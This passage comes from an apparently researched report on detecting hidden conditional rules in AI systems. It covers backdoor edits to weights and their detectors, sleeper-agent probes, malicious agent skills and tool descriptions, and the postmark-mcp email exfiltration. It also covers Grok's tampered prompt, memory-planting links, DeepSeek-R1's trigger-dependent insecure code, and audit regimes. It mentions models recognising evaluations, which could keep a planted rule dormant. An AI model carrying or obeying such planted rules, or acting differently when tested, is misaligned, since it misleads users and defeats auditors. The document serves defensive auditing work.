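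Much of the detector's precision therefore comes from knowing how the edit works. The test set was also small, with only 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints. The 9.7% is three of the 31 clean models, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints were variants of the same three base models, and the detector had seen other variants in training. Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

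### How many flags are correct

A false-positive rate of 9.7% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how rare tampering is. If π is the share of checkpoints that somebody has tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(tampered | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with and a site scans 100,000. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 tampered checkpoints and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1% of its roughly 9,780 flags would be correct.

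The table gives the same calculation for the two agents. The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common tampering is.

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 is tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

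Astra misses more edits than the detector, but its flags are more likely to be correct because it raises so few false alarms. Its 1.0% false-alarm rate is based on one wrongly flagged model, so the 7.0% is very uncertain. A site could run the detector first and send only the flagged checkpoints to Astra. About 41% of the checkpoints that both flagged would be tampered with if the two made their mistakes independently, but they probably don't, because two of the detector's measurements came from studying how language models had spotted the edits.

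The results are much more useful when auditors already have reason to be suspicious. If one in ten checkpoints from a given uploader has been tampered with, about half of the detector's flags are correct.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has been tampered with, a pass from the detector lowers the probability of tampering to about one in 10,500, and a pass from Opus lowers it to only about one in 2,300. Both figures apply only to this kind of edit, and neither pass changes the probability that somebody has planted a line in the system prompt.

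### Comparing with the original weights

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). This means comparing the model's weights directly with the originals.

Without the original model, an auditor can only check whether a neuron looks unusual compared with its neighbours. Clean models also contain unusual neurons, which cause false alarms. An auditor who has the original can subtract its weights from those of the model under audit, which cancels out the oddities they share and leaves the edited neurons.

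If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is suspicious, and a matching digital fingerprint shows that there is none. The comparison is harder when someone has legitimately fine-tuned or compressed the model, because most of the weights then differ. Zeng and colleagues point out that such changes are broad, whereas their edit changes a few neurons by a large amount. In the 8-billion-weight model, the seven edited neurons out of 12,000 would stand out against small changes everywhere else. An attacker who knows this might try to spread the edit over more neurons or make it during a real fine-tuning run.

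Besides locating a change, comparing checkpoints can also identify features linked to a hidden behaviour. A 2024 post on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, describes a method that tracks a model's internal features through fine-tuning. The method isolated such features for the hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, but it requires both checkpoints and the data used to train them, which the buyer of a model seldom has.

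If there is no original, an auditor can build a substitute. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on ordinary prompts. According to *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a summary of the same work, the imitation carries over to new ordinary prompts but not to the hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences between the models help to locate that behaviour. The differences also appear on inputs close to the trigger. In the Harry Potter test, this method ranked the one relevant text second out of 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so an auditor would still have had to recognise which text was relevant.

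These comparisons don't help if the original already contains the rule, as a release trained on poisoned web text might. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about cryptographic signatures, which show who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

### Static audits and activation reading

Static weight audits, including Microsoft's scanner, can't detect a rule stored outside the weights. The scanner does run the model, but only on its own test inputs.

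Activation reading has a chance of detecting such a rule, because the internal signals depend on the input as well. Write them as

h = f(w, z)

where w is the weights and z is the complete text the model receives. If a note about Halden is part of z, it can affect h whether it came from memory, a document or a tool definition. A monitor could in principle register it without knowing its source.

However, if the harness doesn't retrieve the note, z and h are the same as in a clean system. The auditor therefore has to run the monitor on the deployed system's real input while the rule is active, which in practice means running it continuously or reproducing the right session.

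The best results so far are for rules in the weights. In 2024, Anthropic published probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Matsuoka reports that the probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build them contained nothing about the trigger. An auditor can therefore catch the behaviour as it begins without knowing the trigger. Matsuoka cautions that a different family of models, or a rule trained to evade a known probe, may not produce the same signals. Text planted after release may not produce them either.

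*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switched the output to French or German. Features inside the models separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language, which depended partly on other features. An auditor who switched off a feature that detected the trigger might therefore leave the hidden behaviour in place.

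There is less evidence about text planted outside the weights. Pulipaka and colleagues tested their probes on poisoned documents but not on the notes saved from those documents.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted, some of which came from lines in the system prompt. In one case, a model invented a file name because its system prompt told it to respond with no other text. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Opus could read the conversation and, in some conditions, use one of three tools that read the model's internal signals. None of the tools improved its predictions.

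The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The output of one tool, which describes the signals in ordinary language, stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that mattered. The researchers established the causes more simply, by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new answers. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1–2.

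An auditor who can read the input and rerun the system may therefore learn more by removing suspicious lines than by reading internal signals. Internal signals might still provide a useful alarm, because recognising a planted instruction is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit, and a monitor built to recognise planted instructions might do better.

### Whether to concentrate on the weights

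Zeng and colleagues explain that rules in the weights deserve special attention because they can respond to harmless text, whereas whoever controls the model's input can look for instructions planted there and filter them out. Reese and colleagues focused on the finished model because many organisations get their models from outside and can inspect only the model itself, not how it was trained.

The opposing view is that few people read the other parts of a system, and that these parts change after the audit. This view fits the concerns of Matsuoka and of Fogel and colleagues.

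The experiments partly support the claim that text is easier to check. Pulipaka and colleagues' best scanner caught nearly all poisoned documents without false alarms, and comparing two chat templates exposes every added line. No method for checking the weights does as well without a reference copy. But the claim holds mainly for text that looks like an attack or that an auditor can compare with a trusted version. Scanners and human readers mostly missed Dai and colleagues' ordinary-sounding tool descriptions, and a sentence that names Halden as the preferred supplier for large orders is much more like those descriptions than like an obvious attack.

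An audit of a weights file remains valid for every copy with the same fingerprint, but memory and tool definitions can change, so an audit of them can be out of date by the next session.

There is still no dependable method for auditing the weights of large models, so research on one is worth funding. But that difficulty doesn't justify a firm checking only the weights of a system it is about to use. The procurement guidelines can be read directly, but that protects the firm only if somebody reads them. An attacker without access to the weights can also still publish a web page that the system might read.

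Splitting the work between two specialists can also leave a trigger undetected. If the Halden rule depends on the assistant's product name, the person who tests the model without the system prompt may miss the rule, and the person who reads the system prompt will find only the name.

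## Evidence from systems in use

Tracing unwanted behaviour in a deployed system to its location requires logs, version histories or tests, which often only the company running the system has. Few of the public cases fully qualify as hidden conditional behaviour, because many had no clear trigger and some were barely concealed.

### Grok's prompt and the code upstream of it

Grok, xAI's chatbot, publicly answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. One was a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement that 404 Media quotes, xAI attributed the behaviour to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X, made at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok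 to give a specific response on a political topic.

Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and clearly out of place. Until then, the change was hidden from them and apparently from most of xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Asking Grok didn't help, since eWeek, citing CNBC, reports that it answered that it had not been programmed to discuss the subject.

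It is less clear whether the rule was conditional. xAI's wording suggests that whoever wrote it wanted a set answer whenever a certain topic came up, and that Grok applied it far too widely. If so, people discovered the rule because of that error. If Grok had followed it only when asked about South Africa, users would have received a slanted answer and might never have suspected the prompt.

The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. This account is second-hand, so the February case adds little to the evidence from the May statement. After the May incident, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

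On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The line was an obvious possible cause, and xAI removed it on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But the published prompt did not settle whether the line caused the behaviour.

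On 12 July, however, xAI named another cause, an update to code upstream of the bot, and said that the language model itself was not involved. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the opening of this statement. The update was live for 16 hours. According to the news station KEYT, xAI listed the instructions responsible, including instructions not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post in the reply. The company said it had removed the old code.

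Grok's behaviour in July depended partly on the post it was answering, since an instruction to reflect a post's tone has more effect on a hateful post than on a friendly one. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* notes that some replies contained Nazi references without any such prompting. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that anyone designed a trigger. If that account is right, an auditor who read only the published prompt could have identified the wrong line as the cause.

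In both cases, the evidence for the location comes mainly from xAI's own statements. Outsiders could see that the behaviour started suddenly and ended within a day or so, which fits a change to text or code better than a newly trained model. However, a company can also switch quickly between two versions of a model, and that would look much the same to users.

### Malicious skills in public registries

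Outsiders can study skills more easily than a company's private prompts, because people publish them in open registries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and searched them in three stages:

1. A search for suspicious patterns, in which a language model helped to read the written instructions, picked out 4,287 skills.
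2. The researchers ran each of these several times in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, with a limit of 60 seconds. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as an undocumented network connection.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

That is about one skill in 630. A single publisher published 85 of the 157 and impersonated a different brand in each, so many of the study's averages largely describe one campaign. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

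The researchers found undocumented features in most of these skills (115), and 18.4% of those features were conditional triggers. Two skills closely resembled the laboratory examples. They stayed dormant until a particular codeword arrived through the harness's hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points.

Sixty seconds is a short time to catch a rule of this kind, so Liu and colleagues examined a sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. Of these, 93.2% had dormant triggers that the test runs had not activated. A dormant trigger need not be malicious, but if all of them were, the total would be about 4,000 malicious skills instead of 157. A further 1.9% of the sample were definite attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests there are about 80 such attacks among the unconfirmed candidates. The researchers therefore call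 157 a lower bound. They also never ran the 94,093 skills in which the first search found no suspicious pattern.

The reported precision, the share of flagged items that really are malicious, is 99.6%. Scans that only read the files reached at most 1.1%. But the 99.6% comes from a test set in which half the skills were malicious. The same test produced an average of 0.6 false alarms for every 30 malicious skills, which would put the precision nearer 98%. In the actual registries, test runs flagged 762 skills. About one in five turned out to be malicious, and human reviewers had to rule out the rest.

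Some of the skills would have been easy to catch with a reference copy. One was a copy of a legitimate presentation tool, with three lines added to a file of nearly 500. The added lines were instructions for the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Comparing the copy with the original reveals the addition immediately, but someone reading only the copy sees what looks like a sensible backup step.

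Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the harmful elements in the skills' main instruction files and only 8.5% in separate program files. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 confirmed malicious skills from 50 accounts on another registry, ClawHub, and found that the large majority attacked through code and few through instructions to the model. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues counted by file, and a line in the instructions that tells the agent to download and run a program is arguably a code attack too.

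*MalSkills* (2026) describes a scanner that found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already ran their own security checks. Data theft was by far the most common aim. The registries are also growing faster than anyone can review them by hand. Liu and colleagues counted 12.6 times as many skills later in 2026 as they had in January.

### Surveys of public tool servers

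*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) is the largest survey of tool servers, covering 67,057 servers collected from six registries in the summer of 2025. Li and Gao scanned the servers from four of these registries for flaws in their code and suspicious wording in their tool descriptions. Their program could extract tools from about 31,000 listings. The others were missing, duplicated, empty or written in a way the program couldn't read.

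The table compares what the scanners flagged with what people found when they checked.

| Survey and target | Flagged | Result of the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, malicious skills | 762 after test runs | 157 malicious (21%) |
| *MalSkills*, malicious skills | 620 | 400 malicious (65%) |
| Li and Gao, security flaws in tool servers | 833 | 37 correct in a sample of 41 (90%) |
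| Li and Gao, suspicious tool descriptions | 18 | Most were demonstrations |

Li and Gao's precision was the highest, at 90%, but they were asking a different and easier question: whether a server had an exploitable flaw, such as passing unchecked input to a database. Such flaws are usually mistakes, and a reviewer can confirm one from the code without judging anyone's intentions. The sample had only 41 servers, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 77% to 97%.

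The 18 suspicious descriptions are closer to hidden rules. Most belonged to proofs of concept, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five others contained instructions for the model to use additional tools, apparently because their authors hadn't realised this could cause trouble. Li and Gao report no description that anyone had planted to harm users.

This is weak evidence that no such descriptions existed. The filter looked for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for tags meant to get the model's attention. It would have missed ordinary-sounding descriptions like those Dai and colleagues tested.

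Two other surveys measured how much damage a planted instruction could do. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and judged that 8.7% of the tools could be used in an attack where outside text makes an agent collect private data and send it away. These tools are legitimate. A file reader, for example, is counted because it can read files. The figure doesn't measure how many people have planted such text.

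Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 instead of reading their listings, and found 68 security flaws worth reporting. Of the 464 servers he confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. An investigator who traces a strange instruction back to a remote tool may therefore find the server gone.

Li and Gao found 516 tool listings that pointed to abandoned or renamed GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Whoever registered one could make an old, trusted listing point to a new tool.

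### An email tool that changed after release

The clearest public case of a tool altered after release is postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email. Its publisher copied the code from the email service Postmark and released it under the same name on npm, a public software registry. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server.

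Monitoring software at the security firm Koi flagged the new version's behaviour, and Koi's researchers then found the added line. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that it had no involvement. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the version in which the package became malicious. The evidence of where the change was made is much firmer here than in the Grok cases, because anyone with both versions of the package could compare them.

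The line was concealed but had no trigger, since it copied every email. It was in the tool's code, so hashing the definition or testing the model would not have found it. One test email could have revealed the copy if somebody had checked the full list of recipients. If the line had copied only emails about invoices, most test emails would have missed it, but comparing the two versions would still have exposed it.

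According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version two days later. These dates suggest a shorter history than Koi's description of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. Fifteen clean versions may look like a long record to someone who checks only the version number.

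Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were affected. Paubox, an email company, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. A download doesn't show that anyone used the tool, so the number of stolen emails is unknown. The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding email until users removed them.

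### Chat templates on Hugging Face

Fogel and colleagues showed that a few added lines in a chat template can carry a hidden rule. In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk describes looking for real examples in the templates of about 156,000 models in GGUF, the most common compressed format for running a model on one's own computer. He needed to download only the first 20 megabytes of each file, because the template is stored near the start.

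Removing duplicates reduced the data to about 1,200 distinct records, and further grouping left about 50 templates to inspect. He found nothing malicious. Where the template in the file differed from the one on the model's public page, the reasons were harmless, such as a different formatting style or support for another program.

This is useful evidence about the public models of January 2026. But Hodgkinson doesn't explain how the grouping treated nearly identical templates, and an altered template would differ from a clean one by only a few lines. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 different templates in April. Their collection of files was larger, but three months of growth in the site seems unlikely to explain all of the difference. The survey also couldn't include templates that firms keep on their own servers.

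### Recommendations planted in memory

The best field evidence about memory is the 50 prompts that Microsoft's researchers found in 60 days. They found them by looking at links to AI assistants in email traffic, rather than by inspecting anyone's saved notes. Such a link can open an assistant with a question already filled in, and these links typically sat behind a button offering to summarise a page. The question asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company.

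The researchers traced the companies and also traced the method to free software, including a ready-made package and website plugins, which its makers advertised as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one of the businesses sold security products.

Anyone who held the cursor over the button could read the whole instruction in the link, but few people do that before they click. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. It is not known how many notes were saved or how many purchases they influenced.

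Microsoft's search method also limited what it could find. The company recommends looking for links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". If a supplier put a false preference into memory through the text of an ordinary web page, as in the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, there would be no such link to find.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The most relevant finding about weights concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

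CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks. It combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, which described who the code was for, and repeated every request five times. Without any added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The description was irrelevant to the tasks, so it should have made no difference.

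CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the exact figure is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the gap is roughly 20 answers. A gap of that size would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so some 120 comparisons should produce a few. Chance is a less convincing explanation because the significant results included Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and not just a random mixture of descriptions. A language model judged the code, and on 85 answers that a person had also rated, its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable were 91% accurate.

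DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned the whole program in its written reasoning and then gave a one-line refusal.

To find where this behaviour came from, CrowdStrike downloaded the full model and ran it directly. This excluded any instructions or filters that DeepSeek's app and paid interface might add. The researchers wrote the system prompt themselves and connected no documents, tools or memory. The prompt contained the sensitive word but no instruction to write worse code in response to it. The learned association must therefore have been in the weights.

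(Even a model run this way normally needs a chat template, and CrowdStrike doesn't discuss it. But a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often showed the same biases more strongly. This fits a tendency that passes from one set of weights to another through training.)

The test would not have been possible with a closed model. An outsider who saw the same results through a provider's interface could not have told whether they came from the weights, a hidden system prompt or a filter.

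None of this shows that anyone wanted the code to be insecure, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write such code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association might then have carried over to the code it wrote, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. A model with a deliberately planted rule could behave identically to one that learned the rule by accident, so an investigator would need the training data, internal documents or a witness to tell them apart.

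The finding resembles the natural trojans of the TrojAI programme, which are working triggers that nobody planted. In Matsuoka's grading of evidence, the finding belongs with released models that show security-relevant behaviour without proof of malicious intent. The malicious skills and postmark-mcp rank higher because they are confirmed attacks in real use.

### Why few known cases in the weights prove little

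None of these cases, including DeepSeek-R1, is a confirmed deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that completed the chain he describes, from a dormant rule through its trigger to large-scale destruction. His review does not rule out a backdoor that someone planted in a popular model and never activated, since that would not complete the chain, or a case that became public after that date.

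Even a complete search that found no confirmed case would be weak evidence that none exist. Suppose that N rules sit in one placement and that investigators discover and publish each of them with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the public knows of none is then

P(no known case) = (1 − q)^N

If the weights of public models contain 50 hidden rules and investigators have a 1% chance of finding each, there is a 61% chance that nobody has reported any. If the code of public tools also contains 50 and the chance of finding each is 50%, it is practically certain that at least one has been reported. These numbers are invented, but a rule is surely much less likely to be found in weights than in text. A firm can compare two versions of an email tool in minutes, while Zeng and colleagues hid a command in a model by editing only seven neurons.

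Rules without a narrow trigger are more likely to reach the public record for the same reason. The line in postmark-mcp acted on every email, and Grok brought up South Africa with people who had asked about baseball. Far fewer people have a chance to notice a rule that acts only for one customer or on one date, and the many dormant triggers in Liu and colleagues' sample show how easily a short test can miss one. Triggers that investigators can guess are also more likely to be reported. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and suggests that other models may react to words nobody has thought to try.

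Conspicuous behaviour gets reported more often too. Thousands of people could see a chatbot praising Hitler, but few would question an order to Halden.

Hidden rules may still be less common in weights than in skills or tools. Liu and colleagues compare the effort of making a malicious skill to writing a phishing email. Training or editing a model takes more expertise, and the attacker then has to persuade people to use it. A thief who wants passwords has little reason to do this while the easier method works. This argument applies less to an attacker who wants to remain undetected for years, who is also the least likely to appear in a list of known incidents.

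Private text is almost as poorly covered as weights, even though people can read it. The surveys of skills, tools and templates included only published ones. None included the firm's procurement guidelines, so a line about Halden in them would become public only if someone at the firm found it and the firm disclosed it.

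## Who can inspect each part, and what audits cover

The firm with the purchasing assistant can read its own procurement guidelines. If it rents a closed model, however, it can't read the weights, and the company that can has never seen the guidelines.

### Who can read, change and log each part

The table shows the usual arrangement when a business builds an assistant on a closed model and reaches it through a provider's interface, though contracts and products vary. Logging a part means recording what it contained when the system acted.

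| Part | Model developer | Hosting company | Deploying business | Tool vendor | User | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reads, changes, logs the version | Holds the files; its contract limits what it may do | No access | No access | No access | Whatever the developer permits |
| System prompt | Receives it with each request; can log it and add text | Same, if it runs the interface | Reads, changes, logs | No access | Usually no access | Whatever the business permits |
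| Retrieval corpus | Receives only the retrieved passages | Same, unless it also stores the corpus | Reads, changes, logs | No access, unless the search is its tool | Often reads some documents and may add some | Whatever the business permits |
| Tool definitions | Receives them with each request | Same, if it runs the interface | Reads, logs, accepts or refuses | Reads and changes them; logs calls to its tool | Sees a name or short description at approval | Definitions from the business, code from the vendor |
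| Agent memory | Receives only the retrieved notes | Same, unless it also stores the notes | Reads, changes, logs if it stores the notes | No access, unless its tool shares the file system | Sometimes reads and deletes own notes | Whatever the business and privacy law permit |

With a closed model, the chat template also stays on the provider's side, so the business can't check it.

The developer sees the most, because each request it receives contains the prompt, the tool definitions and the retrieved text. But it doesn't receive the documents and notes that the search left out, or the code behind a remote tool. It also can't tell whether the firm has a framework contract with Halden.

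If the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, it takes over the hosting company's role and most of the developer's. It can read the weights and the template, record the exact tokens the model receives, and use all four audit methods. But it loses whatever monitoring the provider did and becomes responsible for checking the downloaded package. It still can't see the code of tools that run on a vendor's server, or the training data unless the developer published it.

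In a third common arrangement, another company hosts an open-weight model. Anyone can inspect the published weights, but the firm has to trust that the host is using them.

### Four levels of assurance

Earlier work on audit access concentrated on the model. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. With white-box access, auditors can also examine the model's internals and fine-tune it. The paper recommended giving them documentation, data and deployment details as well.

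*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the whole company that develops the model. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs are its own rough estimates, and the dates for the upper levels assume early investment.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
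| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs and data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
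| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so neither level protects much against a developer that planted a rule on purpose. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, done by the evaluation organisation METR, among the first AAL-1 audits.

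More access doesn't solve the detection problem either, because even an AAL-3 auditor has no dependable way to find a trigger in a large model's weights.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one component correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole system. One is configuration drift, where the model stays the same but someone changes the system prompt, retrieval sources, tools, memory or routing between models, so the audited configuration is no longer the deployed one. Another is assuming that a system is safe because each of its components is safe. At AAL-2 in their proposal, auditors check that the models and systems they examine are the ones in use.

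The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover a developer's products, computing hardware and decision-making. A furniture guideline on a customer's server falls outside all three, so someone at the purchasing firm has to arrange a separate check of it.

### What the EU Code covers

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later.

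The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the most capable models and expressly not to AI systems. Several of its provisions nevertheless reach beyond the weights:

- Tests must match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent tools and an equivalent harness.
- Evaluators must receive the system prompt and, where appropriate, access to internal signals.
- The developer must give the system prompt to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model.
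- On request, it must also describe how the model fits into AI systems, as far as it knows.

The Code doesn't mention retrieval corpora or agent memory. A developer could argue that a realistic harness includes both, or could test with neither and claim to have matched the expected use. The tests cover four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation) and any others the developer identifies as systemic, and a preference for one chair supplier is unlikely to count as one.

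One provision, which concerns planted rules more directly, requires developers to guard against sabotage of training, normally by checking the training data for signs of tampering. However, it is part of a commitment mainly about preventing theft, and a model is exempt if a more capable one is openly downloadable. A planted rule in an exempt model could still harm its users, even though theft of that model may matter little.

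In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that developers must submit the prompts of all their own products that use the model. He thinks the Code probably doesn't cover prompts written by other businesses, since a developer can't foresee them. If his reading is right, the AI Office would receive the prompt for a developer's chat app but not the one for the purchasing assistant.

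The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary, is more relevant to the purchasing firm because it applies to "system operators" as well as developers. The UK government expects them to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to investigate outside providers before using them. That investigation could cover tool vendors and include reading their tool definitions. Limited permissions would reduce the damage if the reader missed a harmful line.

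### What developers test before release

Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's safety tests, show that test results can depend heavily on the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports weaker answers in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A business that uses the same weights with its own prompt doesn't automatically get that improvement.

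Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same effect. The two have identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic states which configuration each test used. The safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both on their own and in longer conversations. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some outside evaluators.

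OpenAI runs its main safety tests without safeguards, to ensure that the model's own behaviour is good enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other tests come closer to real use, including chats with connected plug-ins and a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company also monitors all use of the released model that involves tools. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to judge the weights, but the simulation and the monitoring are more likely to catch a rule that depends on a tool or a document.

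Neither company has the purchasing firm's guidelines or saved notes, so neither can run such tests with them. Models can also often recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal signals largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. If someone planted a rule triggered by real use, this ability would help the rule stay dormant during an audit.

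The first version of Fable 5 included a safeguard that reduced Claude's effectiveness when a request concerned the development of leading AI models. The original card, quoted in a Hacker News thread on the *System Card*, says that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". jc-aiwiki, a secondary summary, lists the methods as altered prompts, changes to internal signals and small additional sets of weights, and puts the affected traffic at about 0.03%. Two days after release, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a switch to an older Opus model, the same kind of response its other new safeguards use.

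Anthropic had disclosed the rule, so it was not strictly hidden, but a customer would have had to find it in a document of more than 300 pages. If the 0.03% figure is right, a tester would have had to sample about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. An audit of the weights alone would also have missed the rule, because Mythos 5 had the same weights.

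### Which system prompts are public

In March 2026, Chan compared which system prompts four developers had published. xAI had published prompts for Grok 4's developer interface, its chat assistant and its assistant on X. Anthropic had published prompts for its web and mobile apps but none for its developer interface, presumably because it adds none there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published no system prompts.

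A published prompt may also leave out part of what the model receives, as Grok's did in July 2025, according to xAI. Chan notes that Grok 4's chat prompt contained an instruction on political questions that the prompt for developers lacked, so an auditor who read one would have learned little about the other.

He suggests three ways for the AI Office to check that a submitted prompt is the one in use. It can ask the developer, compare the prompt with versions that outsiders have extracted, or request documents on how the developer prevents unauthorised changes. Extracted prompts are unreliable, and the other two checks depend on the developer's honesty. An official who could inspect the running service would have much better evidence.

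### Confirming that the audited system is the one in use

When a firm runs a model on its own machines, a matching hash shows that the file is the one the auditor examined. When another company hosts the model, the firm receives only the model's answers, so the host could supply the correct hash and run a different file.

An operator can protect text in the same way by signing the approved system prompt, template and tool definitions, and configuring the harness to start only with those versions. Like pinning, signing catches only changes made after approval. It is impractical for memory because the system itself rewrites it.

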